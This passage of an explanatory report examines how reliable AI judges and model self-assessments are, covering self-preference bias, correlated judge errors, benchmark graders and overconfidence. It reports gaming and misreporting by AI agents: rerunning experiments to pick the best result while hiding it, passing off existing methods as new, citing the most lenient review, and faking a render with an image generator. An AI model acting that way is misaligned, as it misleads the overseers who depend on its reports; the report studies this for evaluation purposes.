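| The writer is the judge's student, using new prompts | 22.3% |
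| They are different models from the same series | 8.9% |
| They are from the same family but different series | 2.8% |

The second and third rows are the most troubling for anyone choosing a judge. The graded model had learned only from a student of the judge, yet the bias was almost as large as with direct training. In these tests, whether the two models came from the same developer mattered less than whether they were linked through training.

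The judges could not reliably identify their students' answers, with accuracy mostly close to chance. A small classifier trained for this task identified the teacher 82.4% of the time, so the students had evidently picked up detectable patterns from their teachers. When another model rewrote the answers to remove stylistic patterns, the score for GPT-4o and Gemini fell from 17.5% to 9.0%. Removing formatting patterns instead reduced it to 9.8%. A judge can therefore favour its students without being able to identify them, and hiding the names of the graded models doesn't solve the problem.

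These students are close to a worst case, since all the answers they trained on came from one teacher. The bias grew with the share of synthetic data in the training mix, and Li and colleagues found no safe threshold. The bias was much smaller, at 5.2%, when the teachers only chose between pairs of the student's answers. Most developers don't disclose their training data, so the size of the effect on commercial models is unknown. The evidence from real leaderboards is thin. Three Vicuna models, which Li and colleagues count as GPT-4's students, ranked an average of 1.33 places higher on a leaderboard judged by GPT-4 than on one based on human votes.

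In 2025 Shashwat Goel and colleagues developed a measure of how similar two models' errors are, after allowing for agreement by chance. According to The Decoder, a technology news site, they found that judges tend to favour models whose errors resemble their own. An outside judge could therefore favour a model because the two behave alike, even if they don't share a teacher model.

### Partiality towards a company or country

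A judge might also favour or penalise a company because of its reputation. Testing this requires an experiment that changes only the name. *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models* (2025) criticised earlier research on judges' preference for their own output for lacking this kind of direct manipulation.

A University of Zurich study varied the stated source of a text, though with countries rather than companies. Four language models made 192,000 assessments of short texts on social, political and health topics. When no source was given, the models agreed with one another more than 90% of the time. Agreement fell sharply when the researchers attached fictional sources to the same texts. All four models, including the Chinese model DeepSeek, were biased against Chinese sources.

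This suggests that a judge doesn't necessarily favour its home country, and that several judges can share a prejudice. It doesn't show how judges treat a rival company's model, because the judges assessed opinions rather than a model's work. Either way, evaluators can easily avoid the problem by withholding the names.

### Judges from different companies make the same mistakes

Judges that favour no system can still make the same mistakes. Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro to forecast the answers to 568 yes-or-no questions that had since been settled. The error was the forecast probability minus the outcome (1 for yes, 0 for no). The correlation between two models' errors averaged 0.77, and all three models overestimated the chance of a yes.

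The formula for effective votes given earlier converts this correlation into an equivalent number of independent judges. To derive it, suppose n judges have errors of equal variance (a measure of spread), and r is the correlation between any two judges' errors. The average of their scores then has an error variance (1 + (n − 1)r) ÷ n times that of a single judge. With m independent judges, that fraction would be 1 ÷ m. Setting the two fractions equal gives m = n ÷ (1 + (n − 1)r), the earlier formula in symbols.

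For Spiro's three models, this is 3 ÷ (1 + 2 × 0.77), or about 1.2, so asking all three is only slightly more informative than asking one.

That figure comes from forecasts by models that are now old, and part of the correlation results from how it is measured. Two forecasters who answered 50% to every question would have perfectly correlated errors, because each outcome would give both the same error. Spiro cites correlations of 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters, but that range comes from other research, so the comparison is only approximate.

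Figures from grading are lower. Kohli's nine judges, which had labelled pairs of sentences, also judged 1,000 items from RewardBench, a test in which a judge picks the better of two answers and the correct choice is known. The average correlation was 0.44, so the nine judges were equivalent to 2.0 independent judges. The table applies the formula to this and other correlations. The last column gives the limit, 1 ÷ r, that a panel approaches as it grows.

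| Correlation between errors | Three judges count as | Nine judges count as | Limit for any number |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (independent) | 3.0 | 9.0 | none |
| 0.20 | 2.1 | 3.5 | 5.0 |
| 0.39 (sentence pairs) | 1.7 | 2.2 | 2.6 |
| 0.44 (RewardBench) | 1.6 | 2.0 | 2.3 |
| 0.77 (forecasting) | 1.2 | 1.3 | 1.3 |

Three judges on a grading task are thus worth about 1.6 or 1.7 independent ones, which is better than 1.2. Reducing the correlation between judges would help far more than adding judges. Nine judges with a correlation of 0.20 would count as 3.5 independent ones, but no number of judges could reach 3.5 with a correlation of 0.39.

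Choosing judges from different companies did little to reduce the correlation between them. On the sentence pairs, the correlation averaged 0.39 for judges from different companies and 0.44 for judges from the same one. The three most correlated pairs of judges all came from different companies: Claude Sonnet 4.5 with Gemini 2.5 Pro (0.60), GPT-4o with Claude Sonnet 4.5 (0.59), and Mistral Large 3 with DeepSeek-V3 (0.56). A panel of the best judge from each of the seven companies was equivalent to only 1.9 independent judges. The company mattered somewhat more on RewardBench, where the correlation was 0.11 higher for judges from the same company than for judges from different ones.

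Any group of judges will tend to fail on harder questions. Kohli tested this by simulating judges that had the same error rates as the real ones on easy, medium and hard items but otherwise erred independently. A majority vote of the simulated judges was right about 94% of the time, while the real panel was right 72.0% of the time. Shared difficulty, measured by how much people disagreed about an item, explained only a small part of that gap. Asking the judges to reason step by step slightly increased the correlation between their errors, from 0.39 to 0.46.

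### What a mixed panel gains and what it leaves

A mixed panel dilutes the favouritism of any one judge, as the vote of five judges did with GPT-5's leniency towards its own code. If one of three judges gives related models 6.7 points they don't deserve and the other two are neutral, the average score is about 2.2 points too high.

But averaging the verdicts of judges from several companies can still leave the ranking unfair to companies with no judge on the panel. The legal benchmark described earlier uses judges from OpenAI, xAI and Anthropic. If each judge scored its own company's models 6.7 points too high, models from those three companies would each gain about 2.2 points on average, while Google's would gain nothing. Adding a Google judge would put these four companies on equal terms, but every other developer would still be at a disadvantage.

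The choice of judges can also change the results of individual contests. Awuni and colleagues compared a full panel of four families with panels in which one judge was related to one of the two competitors. The result changed in 18.5% of comparisons, meaning that a different competitor won, a win became a tie, or a tie became a win. Family preference can't explain all of these changes, because judges also differ in taste and reliability. Removing one family from the full panel changed between 2.2% and 13.4% of results, depending on the family.

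Panels are also more accurate than their typical member. The nine judges of the sentence pairs were right 67.5% of the time on average, against 72.0% for their majority vote. An evaluator who doesn't know which judge is best would therefore do better with the panel. The best single judge, Qwen3-32B, scored 71.8%, almost the same as the panel. On the other three sets of questions, including RewardBench, the best judge beat the panel by 2.5 to 6.5 points.

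However, Kohli needed the correct answers to find out which judge was best, and the best judge varied between sets. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was the most accurate on one of the other sets, with 84.2% against the panel's 77.7%. Giving more weight to the more accurate judges improved on a simple majority by at most 0.2 points. Removing a judge sometimes helped more. Without Gemini 2.5 Pro, whose errors closely matched those of Claude and GPT-4o, the panel's accuracy on the sentence pairs rose by 1.3 points.

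The judges on a panel can agree because they share a mistake, so an evaluator has to compare their verdicts with something other than another model's opinion.

### Tests that models set for one another

One alternative is to let models write the questions and have a program mark the answers. *SKATE, a Scalable Tournament Eval* (Gould, Mlodozeniec and Brown, 2025) does this in a game of 50 rounds. In each round, every model writes a short piece of code and asks all the players, including itself, what the code will output. The system runs the code to find the right answer, so no judge's opinion affects the marking. Each model must also supply nine wrong answers to its question and avoid repeating its earlier questions.

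Models can be sensitive to the order and content of multiple-choice options, so the system asks each question several times, each time showing the right answer with three of the nine wrong ones. It stops when its estimate of the model's accuracy is stable enough. It then compares the players' results in pairs and updates each player's skill rating and the uncertainty of that rating.

In trials with six models, weaker models wrote questions that consistently revealed differences between stronger ones. This is encouraging because judges are often less capable than the models they grade. A model can write a hard question without being able to answer it, because running the code gives the correct answer.

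Bias can still enter through the questions, since Gould and colleagues found that models can write ones that suit their own abilities. The prompt encouraged this by presenting the task as a game and rewarding right answers. Every player sets questions, which limits how much any one model can skew the result. But if several players came from the same family and shared the same strengths, their questions might favour one another, much as related judges do on a panel.

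The team also varied how much the players knew about earlier questions and results. With more information, some models adjusted the difficulty of their questions, but the final rankings barely changed. Of the four models in this part of the study, Claude Sonnet 3.5 came first and Claude Haiku 3 last. Gould and colleagues expect more capable models to make better use of such information, and a capable judge might also grade strategically.

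Predicting the output of code is a narrow skill, although many puzzles in mathematics, spatial reasoning and games can be written as problems of this kind. The method works only where a program can establish the right answer, which excludes much of the professional work that evaluators use judges to grade.

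## Automated judges compared with human experts on professional work

When no program can mark a piece of work, the best check on an automated judge is to have human experts grade the same work. Few benchmarks have done this because it is slow and expensive for long professional projects. The most informative comparison is from the Remote Labor Index, where an automated judge matched human graders on older models but gave two newer models more than twice the score that people gave them.

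### How people grade the Remote Labor Index

The Remote Labor Index measures how often an AI agent can complete a freelance job well enough for a client to accept the result. The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, and the data company Scale AI built it from 240 projects, most of which they bought from freelancers on Upwork (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, *Remote Labor Index*, 2025). Each project includes the client's brief, the input files and the work a professional delivered. The jobs include architecture, animation, audio production and data analysis, and the median job took the professional 11.5 hours.

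Three people compare each AI deliverable with the professional's and decide by majority vote whether a reasonable client would accept it. The automation rate is the share of projects accepted. Mazeika and colleagues first tried giving the evaluators a detailed rubric for each project, but found that work could satisfy the rubric and still fall short of professional standards, especially in design. Benchmarks that rely on rubrics may have the same problem, since the final score can be too high even when the judge grades every criterion correctly.

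The human evaluators agreed with one another 94.4% of the time, but this is weak evidence that their judgments were reliable, because nearly all the work was unacceptable. Two people who each accepted 3% of projects at random would agree about 94% of the time. The team rechecked every AI deliverable that the evaluators had accepted, but this couldn't find good work that they had wrongly rejected, so the human scores may be slightly too low.

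Those scores have risen quickly. In October 2025 the best agent completed 2.5% of the projects. In July 2026 the newsletter Import AI (2026) reported a score of 16.1% for Claude Fable 5. The benchmark's leaderboard, Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*, now lists that score as 15.8%.

### A judge tuned on older models

As models improve, the benchmark becomes more expensive to grade, so its makers tried to automate the grading. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* describes their judge, an agent running on a frontier model. It opens the AI's deliverable and the professional's in real applications, inspects them as a client would, and decides whether the client would accept the AI's work.

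The researchers controlled how strict the judge was with a single threshold for every project. They tuned it on four earlier systems: Claude Opus 4.5, Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.2 and Manus 1.6 Max. People had accepted 3.3% of the work from these systems, so the researchers chose a threshold at which the judge accepted about the same share. The leaderboard scores correspond to 32 accepted deliverables out of 960, so they had few examples of good work to tune on.

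They then ran the same judge on two models that had played no part in the tuning.

| Graded model | Accepted by people | Accepted by the judge | Overestimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four earlier systems | 3.3% | about 3% | about 1× |
| GPT-5.5 | 6.25% | 17.9% | about 2.9× |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.33% | 18.8% | about 2.3× |

Chance is unlikely to explain the gap. People accepted 15 of GPT-5.5's 240 projects, which gives a 95% confidence interval of about 4% to 10%, far below the judge's 17.9%. The choice of threshold doesn't explain it either, since the researchers found similar overestimates across the thresholds they considered reasonable.

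The judge still ranked the models in nearly the same order as humans did, with a Spearman correlation of 0.90 (1 means identical rankings). Both new models came out well ahead of the earlier ones. The Center for AI Safety concludes that such a judge is useful for tracking relative progress, but not for measuring a model's absolute capability.

Even the first half of that conclusion holds only for the order of the models, not for the size of the improvement. GPT-5.5 completed about twice as many projects as the earlier systems according to the human grades, but about six times as many according to the judge. Comparing one model's judge score with another's human score would also be misleading, because the judge's score for GPT-5.5 is higher than the human score for Fable 5, although people accepted more than twice as much of Fable 5's work as of GPT-5.5's.

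### The implied false-pass rate

The pass-rate equation implies that the judge's error rates changed between the earlier models and the new ones. Between the earlier models and GPT-5.5, the true pass rate rose by about 3 percentage points, while the judge's reported rate rose by about 15. If the judge's true-pass and false-pass rates had stayed the same, the reported rate could not have risen more than the true rate, because each additional acceptable project adds at most one pass.

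Rearranging the equation gives the false-pass rate:

false-pass rate = (reported rate − true rate × true-pass rate) ÷ (1 − true rate)

The Center for AI Safety hasn't published the judge's true-pass rate, so this calculation assumes that the judge accepts 90% of acceptable work. The judge's false-pass rate is then (17.9% − 6.25% × 0.9) ÷ 0.9375, or about 13%, for GPT-5.5's work. It is about 12% for Opus 4.8 and close to zero for the earlier systems. The table shows how these estimates change under less favourable assumptions.

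| Assumed true-pass rate | False-pass rate, earlier systems | False-pass rate, GPT-5.5 | False-pass rate, Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | about 0% | 13% | 12% |
| 70% | 1% | 14% | 14% |
| 50% | 1% | 16% | 16% |

These figures are inferred, but the results for the new models depend little on the assumption. The judge accepted 43 of GPT-5.5's projects and people accepted 15. Even if the judge accepted all 15 of those, it also accepted 28 of the 225 projects that people rejected, or 12.4%. The same calculation gives a minimum of 11.4% for Opus 4.8.

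The near-zero false-pass rate for the earlier systems is less certain, because the researchers matched only the total number of passes. A judge can pass the right number of projects and still pass the wrong ones. Even if every one of its passes on the earlier systems was a mistake, the false-pass rate would be about 3%, and the rate on the new models would still be well over three times as high.

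The calculation treats the human verdicts as correct. If the evaluators wrongly rejected some good work, the judge made fewer mistakes than calculated. But human error could explain the whole gap only if the evaluators wrongly rejected about two-thirds of GPT-5.5's acceptable projects, which is hard to believe when each verdict was a majority vote among three trained people.

### Why the judge missed the failures

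One of the projects requires a floor plan, furniture layouts and photorealistic renders of a redesigned bathroom, based on a scanned property plan, photographs and measurements. A render is an image that software produces from a 3D model. GPT-5.5 submitted a convincing picture of the bathroom, but it had made it with an image generator. The 3D model it submitted with the picture was misshapen and had no surface textures. A judge would have to open the 3D file and inspect the geometry to catch the fake.

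The Center for AI Safety uses this example to explain the judge's overestimates. Checking a deliverable properly means operating professional software, one of the things today's agents do worst, so the judge has the same weaknesses as the models it grades. The judge had the professional's deliverable for comparison, but comparing two 3D projects takes much the same skill as inspecting one. A reference solution helped GPT-4 far more when it graded maths answers, because comparing two written answers is easier than solving the problem.

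This account could also explain why the judge overestimated only the newer models. Many of the earlier agents' failures were easy to spot. Mazeika and colleagues found that 35.7% of deliverables in the original study were incomplete and 17.6% had corrupted files. One typical failure was an eight-second video in place of an eight-minute one. When a stronger model fails, it is more likely to submit a complete set of files that open properly, so the judge has to examine their contents to find the fault.

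The explanation is plausible, but nobody has published a direct test of it. If it is right, the judge's false passes should occur mostly in projects that are hard to inspect, such as 3D design, and a judge that is better at using software should give fewer of them.

A change in how the agents worked may also have contributed. In the benchmark's newer set-up, an AI critic opens the files, takes screenshots and checks the work against the brief. The agent then revises its work until the critic approves it or the budget runs out. The Center for AI Safety found that this improves the deliverables. The revisions may also remove flaws that an AI reviewer can detect but leave those it can't, so that a judge with similar abilities finds fewer flaws. Having the judge grade work produced without the critic would show how much the critic affects the grades.

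### GDPval's automated grader

OpenAI's *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues) has the same purpose as the Remote Labor Index but uses different tasks, taken from 44 occupations. It relied mainly on human graders from the relevant occupation, who compared a model's deliverable with a professional's without being told which was which. An expert's first grading of a task took 109 minutes on average and cost an estimated $86.

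To offer a cheaper option for the 220 public tasks, OpenAI trained a grading model based on GPT-5. The grader receives the request, the reference files, two deliverables and a rubric that experts wrote and reviewed, and picks the better deliverable. A verdict scores 1 if it favours the model, 0 if it favours the professional and 0.5 for a tie. For each deliverable, the team then calculated:

agreement = 1 − |expert's score − grader's score|

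The average agreement was 65.7% between the grader and an expert, and 70.8% between two experts. This five-point gap is larger than it looks, because a grader that called every comparison a tie would score at least 50%.

The agreement between two experts is also lower than the score a perfect grader would get, because both experts sometimes make mistakes. Suppose there are no ties, every expert is right with probability q, and experts make their mistakes independently. Two experts then agree when both are right or both are wrong:

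q² + (1 − q)² = 0.708

This gives a q of about 82%, so a perfect grader would agree with an expert 82% of the time. On the same assumptions, OpenAI's grader is right about 74% of the time, compared with 82% for an expert. A five-point difference in agreement can therefore correspond to a difference of about eight points in accuracy. The assumptions are crude, since experts can share mistakes or simply have different tastes.

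Agreement rates also don't show whether the grader's mistakes mostly favour models, making the models' win rates too high, or cancel out. The grader agreed with experts less often on the work of capable OpenAI models, which Patwardhan and colleagues link to self-preference. Difficulty may also contribute, since experts disagree more with one another about strong models, whose work is harder to tell from a professional's. But difficulty probably doesn't explain the whole gap, because on other companies' models the grader's agreement with experts came closer to the experts' agreement with one another.

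The grader also has no internet access, can run only Python code, displays some fonts incorrectly and processes sounds other than speech poorly. For these reasons, Patwardhan and colleagues excluded 12 of the 220 tasks, so the 65.7% covers only tasks the grader was equipped to handle. OpenAI's *Measuring the performance of our models on real-world tasks* (2025) says the grader is less reliable than experts and doesn't replace them. The research group Epoch AI likewise graded by hand when it tested models on its own work.

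OpenAI announced plans for later versions of GDPval, but the extensions in use in late 2026 come from other organisations. *Joules-to-GDP* (2026) adds 83 tasks, which cover 36 more occupations and typically take an expert longer, though its results are based on OpenAI's original 220 tasks. Artificial Analysis's GDPval-AA, now at version 2.1, only compares models with one another, so it can't measure how often a model's work is as good as a professional's, as the original GDPval does.

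### Essay marks pulled towards the middle

The Remote Labor Index judge was too generous to models whose work mostly failed. In a study of university essays, judges instead overrated weak work and underrated strong work. Because students wrote the essays, the study is evidence about how judges treat open-ended writing, but it does not measure errors in AI benchmarks.

Corsi, Abo-Tabik and colleagues (2026), in *Machine–human agreement in marking undergraduate assignments*, had Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 Flash mark 761 psychology assignments from Cambridge, Manchester Metropolitan and Nottingham universities. The University of Cambridge says 125 students volunteered the assignments, about six each. Every assignment already had an official mark out of 100.

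All three models' marks tended towards about 61. On average, they gave 11.6 points too many to work that human markers had marked below 50, and 11.9 too few to work that had received a First (70 or above). They were within two points for work with official marks of 60 to 64. When the official marks for two assignments differed by 10 points, the models' marks typically differed by only 2.5 to 3.

Some of this would happen with a second human marker too. A very high mark sometimes reflects a generous marker, so another person would tend to mark the same essay lower. Earlier studies of similar material found correlations of 0.47 to 0.93 between human markers. If both markers spread their marks equally widely, a 10-point difference in the first marker's marks would become 4.7 to 9.3 points in the second's. The models' 2.5 to 3 points is below that range.

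Averaging the three models' marks, one of the usual remedies, was no more accurate at any of the universities than using the best single model, because the models tended to make the same mistakes. All three erred in the same direction on 63.4% of assignments. Corsi and colleagues would have expected 18.8% if the errors had been independent. The models agreed with one another most closely at Manchester Metropolitan, where they matched the human marks least well.

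Instructing the models not to bunch their marks in the middle improved none of them and made Claude less accurate. Giving them the university's full rubric didn't help any of them either, and it increased Gemini's average error by 1.3 points.

Adding 3.9 points to all of Claude's marks worked better, reducing its average error from 7.4 to 6.7 points. But when the researchers also stretched the marks to match the spread of the human marks, the average error rose to 7.6 points, because this enlarged Claude's mistakes along with the real differences between assignments.

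Cardiff University reports that, as in the Cambridge-led study, models' marks bunched towards the middle in a separate study of essay marking. However, these models gave higher average marks than people in all but one case, whereas those in the Cambridge-led study gave lower ones.

If judges compress the scores of AI-written reports in the same way, the gaps between models' scores will also shrink, and real improvements at the top will be hard to see.

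### Where judges and experts agree

Judges do much better on some other kinds of work. In *LLM-as-a-judge validity is strongly task-dependent across physics assessment formats*, Yeadon, Hardy and colleagues (2026) had five models from different companies grade essays, plots made with code, and answers to physics questions. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had written the answers, so in this part of the study AI models graded AI work.

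The judges' rank correlation with human markers was above 0.6 for the questions, above 0.83 for the plots and close to zero for the essays. When the researchers showed the judges sample essays with marks, the judges' average mark moved close to the human average, but their ranking was no better. The tuned threshold in the Remote Labor Index has the same weakness, because matching the human average doesn't show that a judge can tell good work from bad.

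Model and human graders also agreed closely on handwritten maths exams. *Automated Grading of Handwritten Assessments with Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) reports that Gemini 3.8 Flash agreed with human graders on whether a student had passed for 85.3% to 92.0% of scripts, depending on the exam. Nearly all the disagreements involved scripts within 1.5 points of the pass mark.

A grader that agrees closely with human experts can still have a small bias. *Reliability of Claude Code as an Agentic AI Grading System* (2026) also found strong agreement with human markers on handwritten university exams, but the AI grader gave 0.68 marks too many on average on a 20-mark scale, enough to turn some narrow fails into passes.

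In the physics questions and maths exams, the evidence is on the page, so the judge doesn't have to find it inside a 3D project. Most questions have a right answer, which leaves less room for taste. Current models can also solve many of these problems themselves or check the work against a solution. People also find such work easier to grade consistently. On the physics questions with published solutions, three human markers gave identical marks 76.7% of the time.

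School essays are a partial exception. *LLM Performance on a Real, Double-Marked GCSE Benchmark* (2026) used English exam essays by pupils in England, each marked by two examiners. The models agreed with an examiner more closely than the examiners agreed with each other. As with GDPval, a perfect judge would easily pass that test when examiners often disagree, so passing it doesn't show that a judge is close to perfect. The English results also rest on only eight questions.

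A judge can sometimes grade work it couldn't do itself, because a reliable solution can make up for missing knowledge. But when Yeadon and colleagues gave their judges false solutions, the marks became less accurate, though the ranking remained reliable. The judge must also be able to compare the work with the solution. The Remote Labor Index judge had a professional's finished project for every job, but a judge that can't operate the software can't make full use of it.

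## What models say about their own abilities and results

Asking a model to assess its own work is cheaper than hiring an expert or setting up a second model as a judge. A model can predict whether it will succeed at a task, report afterwards how well it did, or compare its work with someone else's. In recent tests, all three kinds of self-assessment have tended to be too favourable. The causes differ, so correcting one kind doesn't fix the others.

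### Predicting success before a task

Early research on predictions of this kind, such as the 2022 paper *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* by Saurav Kadavath and colleagues, used questions that a model answers in a single step. Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, moved on to programming, where software tests settle whether the model succeeded. They showed models from the Llama, GPT and Claude families 1,140 short Python tasks and asked how likely each model was to solve each task in one attempt. The prompt warned that a later failure would be a very costly mistake. The models then attempted the tasks in a separate run, which gave a simple measure of error:

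overconfidence = average predicted chance of success − share of tasks solved

Every model was overconfident, despite the warning. Among the Claude models, the more capable ones were less overconfident, but the Llama and GPT models showed no such trend.

A model can overestimate its overall success and still predict which tasks are harder for it. Barkan and colleagues calculated the chance that a model had given a higher probability of success to a randomly chosen task it solved than to a randomly chosen task it failed. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect ranking scores 1. A model that predicts 95% for every task it will solve and 85% for every task it will fail scores 1, even if it fails most tasks. Most of the models scored above 0.5. Their predictions, like many judges' grades, are therefore more reliable for ranking than as absolute values.

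The team next tested whether experience would make the models' predictions of their own success more accurate. Each model received nine job offers in a row, and on each job it earned $1 for a correct program or lost $1 for a faulty one. The model stated its chance of success, then accepted or declined. If it accepted, it learned the result before the next offer. Half the tasks were solvable by all the models and half by none, so accurate predictions would have averaged 50%. After eight offers, every model's average prediction was still above 50%.

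A model in this position is in effect grading work it hasn't done yet, and its earnings depend on something close to a judge's true-pass and false-pass rates:

expected profit per offer = $0.50 × (share of solvable tasks accepted − share of unsolvable tasks accepted)

A model that accepts everything earns nothing on average. One that accepts 70% of the solvable tasks and 30% of the unsolvable ones earns 20 cents per offer, and a perfect forecaster earns 50 cents. GPT-4.1 barely changed its predictions, and its profit stayed near zero. Claude Sonnet 3.5 was declining about half the tasks by the fifth offer, and its profits rose. It had become more cautious, which let it profit from its limited ability to tell solvable tasks from unsolvable ones, though that ability had not improved.

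The models also used their stated probabilities when deciding whether to accept job offers. Each one fairly consistently accepted offers when its prediction was above a cut-off and otherwise declined. Their decisions were reasonable given these predictions, which were too high.

Barkan and colleagues examined whether a model's forecast of its own success improves once it has started work and seen what the task involves. They tested ten models on 499 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark in which an agent repairs faults in real software. After each command, the agent estimated its chance of eventually succeeding. The researchers told the agent that accurate estimates mattered more than successful repairs.

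Only GPT-4o became substantially less overconfident as it worked. The Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident. Their confidence rose quickly on tasks they later solved, but it also rose slowly on tasks they later failed, and by the later steps they were worse at telling the two apart than at the start. Several Sonnet models did much better when they reflected on the finished repair. Models trained to reason at length before answering were no better than the others at forecasting their own success, and some were worse.

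The newest models in these experiments, GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, are now about a year old. The team also switched off hidden reasoning in the first two experiments, because a model could otherwise have solved the task before making its forecast. They did not ask people to forecast their own success on the same tasks. Trent Cash and colleagues, in separate research on trivia and hand-drawn pictures, found that models' confidence was usually about as accurate as people's, or more so. Models may therefore be no more overconfident than people, but an evaluator still can't use a model's forecast as a score.

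### Reporting results after a task

Epoch AI found that a model's report on finished work was no more reliable than a forecast, even though the model had the results in front of it. The finding comes from InnovationEval, a test of whether AI agents can make a discovery in machine learning without human help. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes the first results, which used a recent human discovery as the yardstick. The discovery was Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), a training technique in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes.

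Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol had not seen the SDPO paper and had no internet access. Each received 3,000 hours of time on graphics processors, the chips used for training, and had to invent a technique that improved on a strong existing method. Fable 5's technique didn't improve performance. By a generous assessment, Sol's achieved 35% of SDPO's gains, but it made training much slower. When Owen and Bye compared scores after similar amounts of training time and excluded gains outside the task, the figure was 15%.

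The agents' write-ups made their results look better. Both agents had repeated nearly identical training runs, which made a high score by chance more likely. Suppose a technique has no effect and its scores vary randomly with a standard deviation of one point. The best of ten runs will then be about 1.5 points above the average, so an agent that reports only that run will appear to have made progress.

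The transcripts show that both agents recognised this problem and went ahead anyway. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" (versions of the model saved at different points in training). In its write-up, it mentioned them only in passing and only for some of the measurements, while Sol didn't mention reruns at all. Both agents also described the new techniques in detail, although these did little, and barely acknowledged the earlier research they had drawn on.

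Owen and Bye say it is unclear how far this was intentional cheating, confusion or incoherent behaviour. Whatever the cause, it is a different problem from overconfidence. An evaluator can correct for overconfidence by lowering a model's forecasts, if they know how far those forecasts usually exceed its results. But to find out that an agent picked the best of several runs, the evaluator has to read the logs or repeat the experiment.

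Two newer models, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, had probably encountered the SDPO paper in training. Astra got the highest score of any model by partly rebuilding SDPO. It had searched the starting code for the term "SDPO", but didn't mention the technique or acknowledge that its method came from existing work. Fable 5.1 tried to build SDPO, gave up after several bad results, and presented another change as its main innovation, although it contributed little to the model's score. Neither model matched the original paper's result, nor did Fable 5 when Epoch AI gave it the paper.

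InnovationEval has so far used only one human discovery, so the 15% is weak evidence of how well agents do research in general. The misleading write-ups are harder to attribute to the choice of task, because four models from two companies produced them.

*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026) describes a similar test based on two unpublished conference papers. The agents had six days and thousands of dollars of computing for each project. They completed all the engineering without help but made little progress on the research questions. The human authors firmly rejected both of the agents' papers. One recurring failure was poor judgment about what makes research good enough to publish.

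According to the trade publication Research & Development World, the agents reviewed their own papers and mostly rated them "weak reject". That rating is only slightly too high. But in their final reports, the agents cited the most lenient of the review tools they had used. Choosing the most favourable of several reviews inflates a result in much the same way as choosing the best of several training runs.

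### Adding a separate critic

The Remote Labor Index, the benchmark of freelance projects, reports that agents were also too optimistic about commercial work. The Center for AI Safety says that worker agents rarely look critically at their own work, so it added the separate AI critic described earlier. With the critic in place, spending more on a project led to better results.

The critic's approval is still a poor measure of quality. The Center set each project's budget, $50 for most models and $150 for Claude Fable 5, to keep too many projects from reaching the limit before the critic was satisfied. The critic therefore presumably approved most projects, yet human evaluators accepted only 38 of Fable 5's 240 (15.8%). Even if the critic approved only half of the 240, people rejected at least 82 of those 120. A separate critic can thus help an agent improve its work without being able to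 tell whether a client would accept it.

### Comparing its own work with a person's

Epoch AI's tests on its own office work suggest that having a human expert's work as an example isn't enough for a model to judge its own work accurately. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes tasks that the group's staff do regularly, such as designing graphics and planning research projects. Epoch AI graded the models against the standard it expects of its employees. A score of 100% would mean that Epoch AI could safely hand the task over to the model.

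In October the two best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met an average of 65% of the criteria. On every task, Epoch AI would have rejected the work or sent it back for changes if an employee had submitted it. The models may also have met the easier criteria and missed the harder ones, so 65% doesn't mean they were about two-thirds of the way to doing the job.

A model's report on its own work can mislead even when the model hides nothing. In a pilot experiment on other models, Astra set their output limit too low, and 22% of the runs returned no answer. Astra then reported these failures as a key finding about the models' abilities, so a reader who had only the report would have blamed the tested models for Astra's mistake.

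Hong's November follow-up, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (2026), covered six models. None met the employee standard on any task, but two Claude models reached the contractor standard at analysing a data centre. Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65% when graded by hand, although the two are roughly level on Epoch AI's index of benchmark results.

Epoch AI's choice of tasks partly explains why no model passed one. By October, Epoch AI had removed a basic chart-making task because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart at the first attempt. The scores therefore leave out some of the work that models can do well enough.

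In the November tests, models also preferred their own output to better human work. This could be favouritism, or the models may fail to recognise why the human work is better. In October, for example, Fable 5.1 had many samples of Epoch AI's style and still produced a graphic crammed with information, while a staff designer made a clean, simple chart. A model that treats fuller charts as better will make the same mistake when it draws a chart and when it compares that chart with the designer's.

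An evaluator could separate these explanations by replacing the judge's own chart with an equally cluttered one from another model, the control used in the blind self-preference experiments. If the judge still chose the cluttered chart, the problem would be a preference for clutter, whereas a switch to the designer's chart would more likely point to favouritism towards its own work. The remedy depends on the cause, because using a judge from another company may reduce favouritism but won't help if that judge also prefers clutter.

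### What a model may know that outsiders don't

A good reason to ask models about themselves anyway is that they may have information that no outside judge can get. Felix Binder and colleagues tested this in *Looking Inward* (2024). They trained one model to predict its own behaviour in simple hypothetical situations, and a second model to predict the first one's behaviour from examples of it. The first model predicted better, which suggests that it was using information about itself that the examples didn't contain. The advantage didn't extend to more complex tasks.

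In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues trained models to behave in particular ways, such as taking financial risks, using examples that never described the behaviour. The models could still describe it when asked. The same year, Iván Vicente Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues recorded the activity inside a model after it had read a question but before it answered, and used the recordings to predict whether the answer would be right. On factual questions, these predictions were better than the model's stated confidence, but they worked less well on questions that required mathematical reasoning. A model's internal activity can therefore contain information about whether it will be right that its stated confidence doesn't reflect.

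Most of this research is about how a model will behave, but whether it succeeds depends on more than its behaviour. A model could predict every line of code it was going to write without knowing that the code would fail a test.

The coding forecasts don't settle whether models have special knowledge of their own abilities either. Some tasks are hard for every model, and a forecaster can recognise them without knowing anything about itself. In the job-offer experiment, that would have been enough for a perfect score, because all the models could solve one half of the tasks and none could solve the other half. A better test would ask a second model to forecast the first one's results, with access to its past record:

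self-knowledge advantage = accuracy of the model's forecasts about itself − accuracy of another model's forecasts about it

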